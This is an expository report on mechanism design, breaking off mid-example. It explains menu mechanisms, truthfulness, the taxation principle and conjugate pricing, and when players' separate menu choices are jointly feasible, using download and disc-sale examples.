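# Menu mechanisms and truthful direct mechanisms: how players' separate choices form a feasible outcome

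## Menus, reports and outcomes: the basic concepts

Mechanism design is the part of economics and game theory that studies how to set the rules of an auction, a market or an admissions system when the participants know things that the organiser does not, especially how much they value what is on offer. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the participants' actions into a result and, usually, payments. One of the simplest kinds shows each participant a menu of options with prices and gives them the option that suits them best. A single participant only has to choose from the menu, as in a shop, but when there are several participants, their choices must also be feasible together.

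A seller of downloadable software has two possible buyers, Ann and Ben. The program is worth 14 dollars to Ann and 12 to Ben, and the seller offers it to each of them for 10. Ann and Ben decide separately, so their decisions can combine in four ways (both buy, only Ann buys, only Ben buys, neither buys). The seller can carry out any of these, because a second download is as easy to supply as the first.

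Now suppose the buyers and prices stay the same, but the seller has only one physical copy, on a disc, and cannot duplicate it. Both buyers say yes, so one of them must go without. Neither buyer has made a mistake, and each price would have been fine if there had been only one buyer.

### Types and outcomes

Ann and Ben are the players. A player's *type*, written $t_i$ for player $i$, is their private information about how much each option is worth to them. Here a type is one number, 14 for Ann and 12 for Ben. With several goods, a type can be a list of numbers, one per good. In school choice, it is a ranking of schools.

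The *local outcome* $x_i$ is the part of the result that player $i$ receives and cares about: 1 if Ann gets the program, 0 if she does not. The *global outcome* $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ lists the local outcomes of all $n$ players, and the *feasible set* $X$ contains the global outcomes that the seller can actually carry out. For the download,

$$X = \{(0,0),\ (1,0),\ (0,1),\ (1,1)\}.$$

For the disc, $(1,1)$ is not feasible. The download has a *product outcome space*, meaning that every combination of the players' possible local outcomes is feasible. Formally, $X = X_1 \times \dots \times X_n$, where $X_i$ is the set of local outcomes possible for player $i$. In *Learning Truthful Mechanisms without Discretization*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this property outcome-separability, and have in mind goods that the seller can reproduce or holds in ample supply.

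The product structure can also fail when nothing is scarce. *A Revelation Principle for Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Schwartz and Wen, 2008) considers two island residents who may have a bridge built. The bridge has room for both and neither can keep the other off it, so only two of the four combinations, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, are feasible.

What the players care about also matters. Ma and colleagues derive local outcomes from preferences. Two global outcomes are the same local outcome for a player if every possible type of that player is indifferent between them. Ann does not care whether Ben has the program, so $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are one local outcome for her. If the program let users exchange files, she would care, and "Ann and Ben both have it" would become a separate local outcome for her. That outcome cannot be combined with Ben having nothing, so even the download example would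 lose its product structure.

### Utility, reports and truthfulness

A player with *quasi-linear utility* values a result at the worth of the local outcome minus the payment $p_i$:

$$u_i = v_i(x_i; t_i) - p_i .$$

Here $v_i(x_i; t_i)$ is what $x_i$ is worth to a player of type $t_i$. Ann's utility from buying at 10 is $14 - 10 = 4$, and Ben's is 2. The formula assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a player however much they have already spent, that no player's budget runs out, and that no player cares what the others pay.

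The seller does not know the types and can only ask the players for them. In a *direct mechanism*, every player reports a type, and the mechanism maps the reports $t' = (t'_1, \dots, t'_n)$ to a global outcome $x(t')$ in $X$ and a payment $p_i(t')$ for each player. Players may report a type other than their true one. The posted price of 10 becomes a direct mechanism if the seller asks each buyer for a number, sends the download to everyone who reports 10 or more, and charges each of them 10.

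Write $t'_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone except player $i$. A direct mechanism is *truthful* if

$$v_i\big(x_i(t_i, t'_{-i}); t_i\big) - p_i(t_i, t'_{-i}) \;\ge\; v_i\big(x_i(t'_i, t'_{-i}); t_i\big) - p_i(t'_i, t'_{-i})$$

for every player $i$, every true type $t_i$, every false report $t'_i$ and every profile $t'_{-i}$ of the others' reports. The true type $t_i$ does the valuing on both sides, and only the report changes. The inequality has to hold case by case and not merely on average, so a player needs no opinion about what the others are like or whether they are honest. It is weak, so a lie may do equally well: Ann gets the same deal whether she reports 14 or 11. Other common names for the property are strategy-proofness and dominant-strategy incentive compatibility.

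A mechanism is *individually rational* if an honest player never ends up worse off than by staying out. Staying out means receiving nothing and paying nothing, so the condition is

$$v_i\big(x_i(t_i, t'_{-i}); t_i\big) - p_i(t_i, t'_{-i}) \ge 0 .$$

The posted price passes both tests. Ann gets 4 from any report of 10 or more and 0 from any lower report, so she can do no better than to report her true value of 14. A buyer with a value of 7 gets 0 by reporting 7 and would lose 3 by reporting 10.

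Small changes to the posted-price rule can remove either truthfulness or individual rationality while preserving the other. If each buyer who reports at least 10 pays the amount they reported, the rule is still individually rational but no longer truthful, because Ann gains nothing by honestly reporting 14 and gains 4 by reporting 10. Nisan's textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* makes the same point about auctions in which the winner pays the declared bid: an honest winner's utility is zero, so bidders shade their bids. If the rule instead keeps the posted price and adds a 3-dollar entry fee for everyone, it is still truthful, because no report avoids the fee. But it is no longer individually rational, because the buyer with a value of 7 pays 3 and gets nothing.

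### Menus and pricing rules

Under the posted price, Ann can get either nothing for 0 dollars or the program for 10. These two options are her *menu*, the set of local outcomes, each with its price, that are open to one player given the others' reports. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, define menus for mechanisms without money, such as those that assign applicants to schools. An applicant's menu is everything she could get by changing her own report while the others' reports stay fixed. They also list older names for menus, including option sets, budget sets and, confusingly, feasible sets. In this report, the feasible set always concerns all players at once.

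Ann's menu may depend on Ben's report. For example, a seller who is unsure of demand could charge Ann 10 if Ben reports at least 10, and 6 otherwise. But Ann's menu may never depend on her own report. The pay-what-you-report rule violates this condition because the same download costs Ann 14 after one report and 10 after another, so the menu cannot list a single price for it. In *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024), a menu sets a price for every bundle of items, and it is well defined only if a bidder's payment cannot vary with their own valuation while their bundle stays the same.

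A *pricing rule* describes a menu as a function $\pi_i(x_i; t'_{-i})$ that gives the price of every local outcome for player $i$, given the others' reports. The function does not depend on the player's own report. An option that is off the menu can have a price so high that no type would pay it. Pricing rules are most useful for long menus. With twenty goods, a full list would have more than a million bundles, but a rule such as "one dollar per good" fits on one line.

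A *menu mechanism* gives each player a utility-maximising entry of such a menu:

$$x_i^* \in \arg\max_{x_i \in X_i} \big[\, v_i(x_i; t'_i) - \pi_i(x_i; t'_{-i}) \,\big], \qquad p_i^* = \pi_i(x_i^*; t'_{-i}).$$

The mechanism uses the player's report only to choose from a menu that is already fixed. Schwartz and Wen describe such a mechanism as optimising on the player's behalf, and a false report cannot improve the player's outcome and may worsen it.

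The utility that a player of a given type gets from the best entry on their menu is the *indirect utility*,

$$U_i(t_i; t'_{-i}) = \max_{x_i \in X_i} \big[\, v_i(x_i; t_i) - \pi_i(x_i; t'_{-i}) \,\big].$$

For a download priced at 10 dollars, the buyer's utility is $\max(0,\ t_i - 10)$, which is zero for values up to 10 and then rises dollar for dollar with the value. It never falls below zero because "nothing for 0 dollars" is always on the menu. Including this entry is the standard way to secure individual rationality, and *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2014) assumes that every menu contains it.

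None of these definitions guarantees that the chosen entries can all be delivered. Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024), in *GemNet*, use the term *menu compatibility* for the property that the players' chosen entries can be carried out together whatever the reports. Menus for the download have this property at any prices, but menus that offer the disc to both buyers at 10 do not. The chosen entries can be delivered when Ann's value is 14 and Ben's is 7, but not when the values are 14 and 12, because both buyers then choose the disc.

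### Lotteries as local outcomes

The seller with one disc could toss a coin whenever both buyers say yes, and charge only the winner. To describe this, let a local outcome $x_i$ be the probability, between 0 and 1, that player $i$ gets the good. A *risk-neutral* player, who cares only about averages, values this chance at $v_i(x_i; t_i) = x_i t_i$, so a half chance of the disc ($x_i = 0.5$) is worth half as much as the disc. Prices become expected payments, so paying 10 dollars with probability one half counts as paying 5.

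The coin toss is a menu mechanism. If Ben reports less than 10, Ann's menu is nothing for 0 or the disc for 10. If Ben reports 10 or more, her menu is nothing for 0 or a half chance for 5. Ben's menu depends on Ann's report in the same way. Ann, with a value of 14, takes the half chance and expects $0.5 \times 14 - 5 = 2$. If she had reported 9, she would have got nothing. Her menu still doesn't depend on her own report, and the two players' choices are now feasible together because two half chances add up to one disc. The mechanism is not very good, since Ben gets the disc half the time although Ann values it more, but it shows that menus can be coordinated while keeping truthful reporting optimal.

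With lotteries, the feasible set for the download becomes the whole unit square of probability pairs, which is still a product. For the disc, it becomes the triangle where $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, interprets such a probability as the expected number of objects that a buyer receives, which makes the inequality an ordinary resource constraint, since there is only one object to hand out. The seller must draw the lots jointly, for example by flipping one coin to choose between Ann and Ben, because flipping a separate fair coin for each would award the disc to both of them a quarter of the time.

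When there are several goods, a local outcome is a list of probabilities, one for each good. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* calls a menu an item-pricing menu if every entry offers a specific item with certainty, and a lottery-pricing menu otherwise.

### The revelation principle

Real sellers seldom ask anyone for a type. A web shop has a button, and an auction house takes bids over several rounds. The *revelation principle* lets theorists study direct mechanisms anyway. Nisan proves the version that matters here, which applies to any mechanism in which every player has a dominant strategy, one that is best for them whatever the others do. A corresponding direct mechanism collects reports, plays each player's dominant strategy for the type they reported, and carries out the result with the same payments. Honesty is best because an honest report makes the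 mechanism play the player's own best strategy, while a lie makes it play the strategy of some other type. In the web shop, Ann would type in 14 and the software would press the button.

According to the official account of the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics, Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973. Several researchers, including Myerson, later independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium, where each player's strategy is best on average, given the others' strategies and the player's beliefs about them. The Bayesian version reproduces one equilibrium of the original mechanism, but the new direct mechanism may have other, worse ones. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that this version holds in every environment only if the designer assumes that the players will settle on the equilibrium the designer likes best, and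 therefore calls it a "principle of optimism". Truthfulness in the strict sense defined above depends less on such an assumption, because an honest report is a best choice whatever the other players do.

This leaves two questions. A menu mechanism fixes prices and then chooses for the player, while a truthful direct mechanism is any rule that satisfies a long list of inequalities. Are the two equivalent, so that every truthful rule, however complicated, can be described by a menu for each player? And since each player's entry is chosen without regard to what the others are taking, when can the seller always deliver all the choices together, as with the download, and when must the menus be coordinated first, as with the disc?

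## Why menus and truthful direct mechanisms are the same thing

Every menu mechanism is truthful, and every truthful direct mechanism amounts to a menu for each player. Economists call this equivalence the *taxation principle*. Both halves have short proofs that consider one player, Ann, and hold the others' reports fixed, so we can drop the subscripts. If Ann reports $r$, she receives the local outcome $x(r)$ and pays $p(r)$. If her true type is $t$, an outcome $x$ is worth $v(x;t)$ to her.

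### From a menu to truthful reports

Suppose Ann faces a menu with pricing rule $\pi$, and the mechanism gives her a best entry for whatever type she reports. If she honestly reports $t$, she gets an entry $x(t)$ with

$$v(x(t);t) - \pi(x(t)) \;\ge\; v(y;t) - \pi(y) \qquad \text{for every entry } y \text{ on the menu.}$$

If Ann reports some other type $r$, she gets $x(r)$. This entry is on the same menu, because her report changes neither the entries nor their prices. The inequality therefore holds with $y = x(r)$, so lying gets her nothing better than $x(t)$. If the other players report differently, Ann may face a different menu, but the same argument applies to it.

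The proof does not depend on the form of $v$ or the kind of outcome. It assumes that a best entry exists and that the organiser can carry out all the players' chosen entries together. Without the second assumption, the menus would not define a direct mechanism.

### From truthful reports to a menu

Now suppose all we know about a direct mechanism is that it is truthful. It could be a long computer program with no prices anywhere in its code.

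Suppose two reports $r$ and $s$ give Ann the same local outcome, but $r$ costs more ($p(r) > p(s)$). If Ann's true type is $r$, she gains by reporting $s$ instead, because she gets the same outcome and pays less. This contradicts truthfulness, so two reports that give the same local outcome must cost the same.

This means that each outcome Ann can obtain has a single price. Collect these outcomes and their prices in a set,

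$$M = \{\, (x(r),\, p(r)) : r \text{ is a possible report} \,\}.$$

The set runs over all the reports Ann could make, so it does not depend on the one she actually makes. And the truthfulness condition,

$$v(x(t);t) - p(t) \;\ge\; v(x(r);t) - p(r) \qquad \text{for every } r,$$

now states that an honest Ann gets a best entry of $M$. So $M$ is her menu. Repeating the construction for every combination of the others' reports, and for every player, turns the whole mechanism into a menu mechanism. Feasibility needs no separate check here, because the outcomes come from a mechanism that could already carry them out.

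For example, suppose a seller of downloads asks Ann for a value between 0 and 20 dollars and applies this rule:

| Ann's report | Chance of getting the program | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| below 8 | 0 | 0 |
| from 8 to just under 12 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 12 or more | 1 | 10 |

The rule is truthful, and its menu has three entries. With a value of 9, Ann expects $0.5 \times 9 - 4 = 0.50$ from the half chance, 0 from nothing and $-1$ from the program. Suppose the seller instead charges 4.50 for the half chance if the report is 11 or more. With a value of 11.50, Ann would report 9 to save fifty cents, so the rule would no longer be truthful.

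### The origins of the principle in the theory of taxation

Peter Hammond published the equivalence in 1979 and restated it in *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies* (1998). Hammond considers an economy with so many people that no single report affects the overall distribution of characteristics. Each person faces a *budget set*, an older name for a menu, which may depend on their identity and on the distribution of characteristics, but not on their own private characteristic. A mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when there are budget sets from which it gives everyone a bundle they like best. To derive budget sets from a strategy-proof mechanism, Hammond uses the construction above, in which a person's budget set contains everything the mechanism would give them after some report.

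This version requires only that people can rank bundles, so it needs neither money nor quasi-linear utility. Without money, the step about equal prices is unnecessary and the menu is just a list of outcomes, such as school places. If bundles include payments, that step requires only that people prefer to pay less, so a dollar can matter more to a poor person than to a rich one.

Hammond also accounts for lies that a person could not carry out. Someone who can earn at most 40,000 dollars a year cannot pose as a person whom the mechanism requires to earn 90,000. The assigned bundle therefore has to be the best only among the bundles in the budget set that the person could carry out.

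Roger Guesnerie, who took up Hammond's idea in 1981, gave it the name "taxation principle". The name fits *anonymous* mechanisms, which treat people with the same characteristics alike, because everyone then faces the same budget set, just as everyone faces the same tax schedule. *Collectively Incentive Compatible Tax Systems* explains this for the income tax. A government that cannot observe how able people are could ask them, then assign each person an income $Y$ to earn and an amount $C$ to consume. If two reports led to the same income but different consumption, nobody would make the report with the lower consumption. Consumption can therefore depend only on income, and the difference $T(Y) = Y - C$ is an income tax. A tax table can achieve everything that even an elaborate questionnaire can.

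The principle covers people who act alone. Suppose a shop sells one kilo of flour for 1 dollar and two kilos for 3. A customer who wants two kilos can get them for 2 dollars by sending a friend to buy the second one. Hammond and Guesnerie both found that ruling out such side deals is much more demanding than ordinary truthfulness. If every good that people can trade among themselves has a fixed price per unit, no finite group can gain by trading on the side. Hammond also proved a converse, under further assumptions about preferences. *Collectively Incentive Compatible Tax Systems* studies a different kind of group manipulation, in which many people jointly misreport how much they value a public good such as a park. One person's report has no effect on a large economy's decision about the park, so individual truthfulness does not prevent this manipulation.

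Jean-Charles Rochet connected the principle with calculus in *The taxation principle and multi-time Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (1985). If Ann's type changes slightly, her indirect utility changes at a rate that depends on the entry she already has, because the gain from switching to a slightly different entry is negligible for small changes. We can therefore infer her outcome from the slopes of her indirect utility. When a type consists of several numbers but the outcome is only one, there are several slopes, and they must all imply the same outcome. This requirement is a system of partial differential equations of a kind used in mechanics.

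Rochet also answered a question that the principle leaves open. It describes truthful mechanisms, payments included, but a designer may start with only an allocation rule $x(t)$ and want to know whether any payments would make it truthful. Dobzinski and Ron (2021), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, credit Rochet (1987) with the general condition, *cycle monotonicity*. Take any list of types $t_1, \dots, t_k$, give each type the outcome meant for the next one on the list, and give the last type the outcome meant for the first. The types' total value must not rise:

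$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} v(x(t_j);t_j) \;\ge\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} v(x(t_{j+1});t_j), \qquad t_{k+1} = t_1 .$$

Adding up the truthfulness inequalities for each type on the list shows that a truthful mechanism must satisfy this condition, because every payment appears once on each side and cancels. Rochet showed that the condition is also sufficient. If a type is a single number that multiplies the amount received, the condition requires only that a higher type never receives less.

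### Finding the menu

The proof shows that a menu exists. One direct way to list it is to run the mechanism on every report Ann could make, but in an auction of $m$ different items the number of possible reports is enormous, because a report can put a separate value on each of the $2^m$ bundles.

Dobzinski (2018), in *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*, measures this difficulty. Since a bidder's menu may change with the others' reports, Dobzinski counts the menus the bidder might face and takes the logarithm, which is the number of bits needed to name one. The mechanism's *taxation complexity* is the largest such number over all bidders.

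With two bidders, the taxation complexity nearly determines how much they must communicate. Each bidder can announce the menu their valuation creates for the other, then name a best bundle from the menu they face, which takes $m$ bits per bidder. The total is at most twice the taxation complexity plus $2m$ bits, apart from any communication needed to settle ties. For the lower bound, Dobzinski proves that if the mechanism is truthful for all possible valuations, running it takes at least as many bits as the taxation complexity.

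With three or more bidders, nobody knows Ann's menu, because it depends on information spread across all the other bidders. Even the price of a single bundle can be hard to find. Dobzinski and Ron trace the difficulty to determining whether the bundle is on the menu, meaning whether any report could get Ann the bundle. They construct a mechanism for which determining this takes exponentially more communication than running the mechanism.

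The principle also helps prove what truthful mechanisms cannot do. A researcher can study the menus these mechanisms would have to offer rather than try to classify all the mechanisms, which may be hopeless. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* does this for three bidders. Roughly, one bidder wants only a particular set of items, which the menu offers at a price $q$. The other two could get a total value of $c$ from the items, but finding a division worth much more than $c/2$ to them would take exponential communication.

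If the first bidder values the set at just over $q$, they buy it. The leftover items may be almost worthless to the other two, so the auction produces a value of about $q$ when $c$ was possible. If the first bidder values the set at just under $q$, they buy nothing, and the auction produces about $c/2$ when $c + q$ may have been possible. The seller has to set $q$ without knowing which case applies. Raising $q$ reduces the potential loss in the first case but increases it in the second, and the best compromise secures a fraction of $(\sqrt{3}-1)/2$, or about 0.366, of the best possible value. The full proof makes this reasoning rigorous and shows that any deterministic truthful auction that guarantees more than 0.366 needs communication exponential in the number of items. A method that ignores incentives reaches one half with far less communication.

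### A price for every outcome

The menu $M$ contains only outcomes that some report obtains, but a pricing rule needs a price for every outcome. An infinite price for all the others would do. Ma and colleagues instead use a formula that gives every outcome a finite price. In their setting there are $m$ goods, each worth between 0 and 1 to a player, and the value of a list of probabilities $x$ to a type $t$ is the sum $t \cdot x = t_1x_1 + \dots + t_mx_m$. Let

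$$U(t) = t \cdot x(t) - p(t)$$

be the utility of an honest player of type $t$ in a truthful direct mechanism. The price of an outcome is then

$$\pi(x) = \sup_{t}\,\big[\, t \cdot x - U(t) \,\big],$$

where the supremum (sup) is the maximum, or the least upper bound if no type attains it. Mathematicians call $\pi$ the *convex conjugate* of $U$.

The formula follows from asking how cheap an outcome can be without disturbing the mechanism. A player of type $t$ already gets $U(t)$. They have no reason to switch to $x$ as long as $t \cdot x - \pi(x) \le U(t)$, or equivalently

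$$\pi(x) \ge t \cdot x - U(t).$$

This has to hold for every type, and the lowest price that satisfies all these conditions is the supremum. The type most tempted by $x$ attains it.

It remains to check that the formula reproduces the mechanism's own payments. Take the outcome $x(s)$ that the mechanism gives to type $s$. The supremum is at least as large as its value at $t = s$, so

$$\pi(x(s)) \;\ge\; s \cdot x(s) - U(s) = p(s).$$

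Truthfulness gives the opposite inequality. A player of type $t$ cannot gain by reporting $s$, so $U(t) \ge t \cdot x(s) - p(s)$, and therefore $t \cdot x(s) - U(t) \le p(s)$. This holds for every $t$, so the supremum is at most $p(s)$. The two inequalities give $\pi(x(s)) = p(s)$.

Finally, $x(t)$ is a best choice for type $t$ at these prices, because by the definition of $\pi$ no outcome gives this type more than $U(t)$, and $x(t)$ gives it exactly $t \cdot x(t) - p(t) = U(t)$.

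Ma and colleagues state the result as their Theorem 2.9. A direct mechanism is truthful and individually rational if and only if it is equivalent to a menu mechanism whose prices are convex in the player's own outcome and never positive when the player receives nothing. The theorem is correct, but the paper's appendix gets some signs wrong, so it differs from the derivation above. It describes the price as the conjugate of $-U$ instead of $U$, and in one step it adds $U$ where it should subtract it.

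In the download example, the formula keeps the three existing prices and sets prices for the chances in between. A quarter chance costs 2 dollars, and the player most tempted by it, who has a value of 8, would break even. A three-quarter chance costs 7 dollars.

### A worked example

Suppose there is one good and one player, whose type is between 0 and 1. If the player reports $t$, the mechanism gives them the good with probability $x(t) = t$ and charges them $p(t) = t^2/2$ in expectation.

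A player of type $t$ who reports $r$ expects

$$t r - \frac{r^2}{2}.$$

The derivative with respect to $r$ is $t - r$, so the best report is $r = t$ and the rule is truthful. Honest utility is $U(t) = t^2 - t^2/2 = t^2/2$. The price of a chance $x$ is

$$\pi(x) = \sup_{t}\Big[\, t x - \frac{t^2}{2} \,\Big] = \frac{x^2}{2},$$

where the supremum occurs at $t = x$. Payment, utility and price all have the same form here, but they are functions of different things. The payment depends on a report, the utility on a true type, and the price on an outcome.

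A graph of $U$ illustrates the formula. At $t = 0.6$ the curve has height 0.18 and slope 0.6, and the slope is the probability that this type receives. The tangent line at that point, $0.6\,t - 0.18$, meets the vertical axis at $-0.18$, and the price of a 0.6 chance is $0.6^2/2 = 0.18$. In general, the line with slope $x$ that touches $U$ from below meets the vertical axis at minus the price of $x$.

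If the probabilities stay the same but the payment rises to $t^2$, a player of type $t$ who reports $r$ expects $tr - r^2$, which is largest at $r = t/2$. The player therefore reports half their true type and expects $t^2/4$, whereas an honest report would give them zero. The seller also does worse. If all types are equally likely, the seller earns $1/6$ on average under the original rule. Under the new rule, the seller would earn $1/3$ if players were honest but earns only $1/12$, because players halve their reports and pay $t^2/4$.

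A rule is truthful exactly when the conjugate formula returns the payments that the rule charges. Under the new rule, an honest player's utility is zero for every type, so the formula gives $\pi(x) = \sup_t\, tx = x$. The rule charges $x^2$ for the same chance, which is less than $x$ for every $x$ strictly between 0 and 1, so the rule is not truthful.

If the seller posts $x^2$ as a price list, type $t$ buys a chance of $t/2$ for $t^2/4$. The direct mechanism with $x(t) = t/2$ and $p(t) = t^2/4$ is therefore truthful. The untruthful rule uses the same price list, but it asks for a type and then assigns an entry that is best for some other type.

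The payment $t^2/2$ need not come from a lucky guess. For a type that is a single number starting at 0, Dobzinski and Ron give Myerson's formula,

$$p(t) = t\,x(t) - \int_0^t x(z)\,dz ,$$

which here yields $t^2 - t^2/2 = t^2/2$. It is the only payment that makes the allocation rule truthful and charges nothing to a player of type 0. Adding a constant to all the payments would preserve truthfulness, and in this example it is the only change that would.

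### What convexity and the price of nothing contribute

Convexity plays no part in truthfulness, and the half of Ma and colleagues' proof that leads from menus to truthful mechanisms never uses it.

A mechanism is individually rational if the price of receiving nothing is zero or less. The 3-dollar entry fee on the download raised that price to 3 dollars, so the mechanism was no longer individually rational. Conversely, if a mechanism is already individually rational, adding "nothing for 0 dollars" to its menu gives no player a strictly better option. The conjugate formula sets $\pi(0) = -\inf_t U(t)$, where inf denotes the greatest lower bound, so the price of receiving nothing is zero or less exactly when no honest player loses.

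A price function is *convex* if a mixture of two outcomes never costs more than the same mixture of their prices. For example, if a half chance costs 4 dollars and getting nothing is free, a quarter chance can cost at most 2 dollars. The conjugate formula always gives convex prices because, for each fixed type $t$, $t \cdot x - U(t)$ is linear in $x$ apart from a constant, and a supremum of such functions is convex.

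Suppose the seller charges 3 dollars for a quarter chance instead. The price function is no longer convex, but the mechanism is still truthful. Nobody buys the quarter chance, since even the player with a value of 8 would lose a dollar on it. At 2 dollars, that player would be indifferent and nobody else would want it. A risk-neutral player values a random mixture of two entries at the average of what they are worth to that player, weighted by their chances, so the mixture is never better than the better of the two. The seller can therefore make the price function convex by offering every mixture of entries at the same mixture of their prices, without giving anyone a reason to switch. If the quarter chance cost 1 dollar, some players would buy it, and the mechanism would be different but still truthful.

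This argument assumes that values are linear in the probabilities. In their appendix, Ma and colleagues allow a player's value to include an extra term $c(x)$ that the seller already knows. The price is then $c(x)$ plus a convex function, so it need not be convex. Convexity has no meaning when outcomes cannot be mixed, such as places at particular schools assigned without lotteries, but the taxation principle still holds. Where it does apply, convexity narrows the search for good prices without excluding any truthful mechanism, and Ma and colleagues build it into their learning algorithm.

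### Ties and missing best choices

A player may have several best entries. In the download example, a buyer with a value of exactly 12 gets a utility of 2 both from the half chance at 4 dollars and from the program at 10. The mechanism may pick either one by any method, and honest reporting remains optimal, because the buyer's utility is the same either way and no other entry gives more.

The seller's revenue, however, does depend on how ties are broken. If many buyers value the program at exactly 12 dollars, the tie-breaking rule decides whether each of them pays 4 dollars or 10. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* breaks ties in favour of the higher price. A seller who does not want to rely on this convention can take one per cent off every price. The half chance then costs 3.96 and the program 9.90, which leaves the buyer with 2.04 or 2.10, so the buyer strictly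 prefers the program. This works for any menu, because the discount is larger on more expensive entries and so can only move buyers towards them. The seller keeps at least 99 per cent of the revenue from favourable tie-breaking.

In the linear setting, ties do not affect average revenue if types are continuously distributed. Indirect utility is a convex function of the type, so it has a well-defined slope at almost every type. Where the slope exists, it equals the outcome, so there is only one best choice. Ma and colleagues make an assumption of this kind about the distribution of types when they compare the designer's results under two similar menus.

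Tie-breaking can also affect how much communication a mechanism needs. Dobzinski constructs a two-bidder mechanism with a taxation complexity of 1, which means that a bidder faces one of at most two menus. But running it takes communication exponential in the number of items, only because its tie-breaking rule is so intricate. When players compete for scarce goods, tie-breaking can also determine whether their choices form a feasible outcome.

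A menu may also have no best entry. Suppose every chance below 1 is free but certainty costs 5 dollars, and Ann values the good at 3 dollars. For every free chance she might take, there is a slightly better one, so the mechanism has no best entry to give her. Convexity does not rule this out, because this price function is convex. The wording of Theorem 2.9 avoids the problem, since no direct mechanism is equivalent to such a menu.

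A menu with finitely many entries always has a best entry. So does a menu whose prices are continuous over a set of outcomes that is bounded and includes its boundary, such as all probabilities from 0 to 1. The neural networks that Ma and colleagues use for prices are continuous, so their menus always have a best entry. A menu built from a truthful direct mechanism has one too, because the outcome the mechanism gives to an honest player is a best entry.

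## When separate choices can always be carried out together

The seller of the download can serve Ben without knowing what Ann has chosen, but the seller of the disc can't, even though only the feasible set differs and the buyers and prices are the same. Separate choices can always be carried out together, whatever the menus, exactly when the feasible set is a product of sets, one for each player.

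### The product theorem and its converse

Let $X_i$ be the set of local outcomes that player $i$ receives in at least one feasible global outcome. The feasible set $X$ is then a subset of the product $X_1 \times \dots \times X_n$, which may also contain infeasible combinations.

Suppose the set of feasible outcomes $X$ equals the product $X_1 \times \dots \times X_n$, and each player $i$ faces a menu with entries from $X_i$, at any prices. For any profile of reports, the entry $x_i^*$ chosen for player $i$ comes from that menu, so it belongs to $X_i$. The combination $(x_1^*, \dots, x_n^*)$ therefore belongs to $X$, and the organiser can carry it out. The proof needs only a best entry on each menu and doesn't depend on prices, types or tie-breaking.

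When separate choices can always be carried out together, the taxation principle implies that any pricing rules whose menus have best entries define a truthful direct mechanism. The designer doesn't have to check Ann's prices against Ben's. Wang and colleagues observe that an auction of digital content with several bidders splits into separate single-bidder problems.

For the converse, suppose that $X$ does not contain some combination $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$, although each $y_i$ is possible for player $i$ on its own. If the organiser offers each player $i$ only $y_i$, free of charge, everyone takes it, and the resulting combination $y$ cannot be carried out.

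Subsidies can have the same effect as a one-entry menu without removing the player's choice or risking making them worse off than staying out. If no player's values for two local outcomes ever differ by more than $K$ dollars, the organiser can pay each player $K + 1$ dollars to take $y_i$ and offer everything else for free. All types then choose $y_i$. So whenever the product condition fails, some individually rational menus fail too.

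### Menus that fit without a product

The converse does not rule out every set of menus. The seller of the disc can offer it to Ann at 10 dollars and offer Ben nothing, and their choices will never conflict. The seller can also offer it to both at 10 dollars if Ben's value is certain to be below 10, because menu compatibility concerns only the types players could have.

A more general method is to find a smaller product set inside the feasible set. With lotteries, the feasible set for the disc is the triangle $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, which contains the square where both probabilities are at most one half. If each menu offers at most a half chance of the disc, the two choices can always be carried out together, whatever the prices. The drawback is that when Ann wants the disc and Ben does not, she still gets only a half chance, and half the time nobody gets the disc.

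The earlier coin toss avoids this waste by letting each player's menu depend on the other's report. In the second-price auction, each bidder's menu likewise depends on the other bids. When the set of feasible outcomes is not a product, a designer must either restrict the menus in advance or make each menu depend on the other players' reports so that the players' choices can always be carried out together.

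### Deriving local outcomes from preferences

The theorem assumes that a player's value depends only on their own local outcome. Suppose the downloadable program lets users exchange files, and it is worth 5 dollars more to Ann if Ben has it too. Without that extra, Ann values the program at 14 dollars and Ben values it at 12. The seller always charges Ann 10 dollars, but charges Ben 13 if Ann reports a value of 12 or more and 10 otherwise.

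If Ann reports 14, she buys the program for 10, Ben does not buy it, and her utility is 4. If she reports 11, she still pays 10, but Ben also buys the program and her utility is 9. She gains by lying because her report changes Ben's menu and she cares about what he chooses. This happens even though the seller can deliver every combination of downloads and Ann's own price never depends on her report. The same problem arises when advertisers affect each other's results.

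The mistake was to treat "Ann has the program" as one local outcome. The grouping by indifference that Ma and colleagues use to define local outcomes prevents it. In symbols,

$$x \sim_i y \quad \text{if} \quad v_i(x; t_i) = v_i(y; t_i) \ \text{ for every type } t_i ,$$

where $v_i$ now values global outcomes. (The formula in their appendix requires only that $x$ be at least as good as $y$, but the surrounding text describes indifference, and only indifference produces groups.)

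In the file-exchange example, Ann has three local outcomes: no program, the program alone, and the program with Ben. Ben has two, with or without the program. Only four of the six combinations are feasible, because Ann cannot have the program alone if Ben has it, or have it with Ben if he doesn't. Grouping outcomes by indifference thus guarantees that players care only about their own local outcomes, and any interdependence appears as infeasible combinations of those outcomes.

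The grouping is demanding because it takes account of every possible type. If even one possible type of Ann, however unlikely, cares whether Ben has the program, the outcome splits in two for her. Differences that matter to nobody are ignored. For example, neither player cares which of two servers sends the download, so the two versions count as one outcome for both.

### Why checking two players at a time is not enough

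Ma and colleagues also state the product condition directly in terms of global outcomes. For any two feasible outcomes $x$ and $y$ and any two different players $i$ and $j$, there must be a feasible outcome $z$ with

$$z \sim_i x \quad \text{and} \quad z \sim_j y .$$

With two players, this is the product condition. With three or more, it is too weak.

Take a canoe-hire firm that has two-seat canoes and never sends one out with an empty seat. Ann, Ben and Carla care only about whether they get a seat, so each has the local outcomes 0 and 1. The number of seats sold must be even, which leaves

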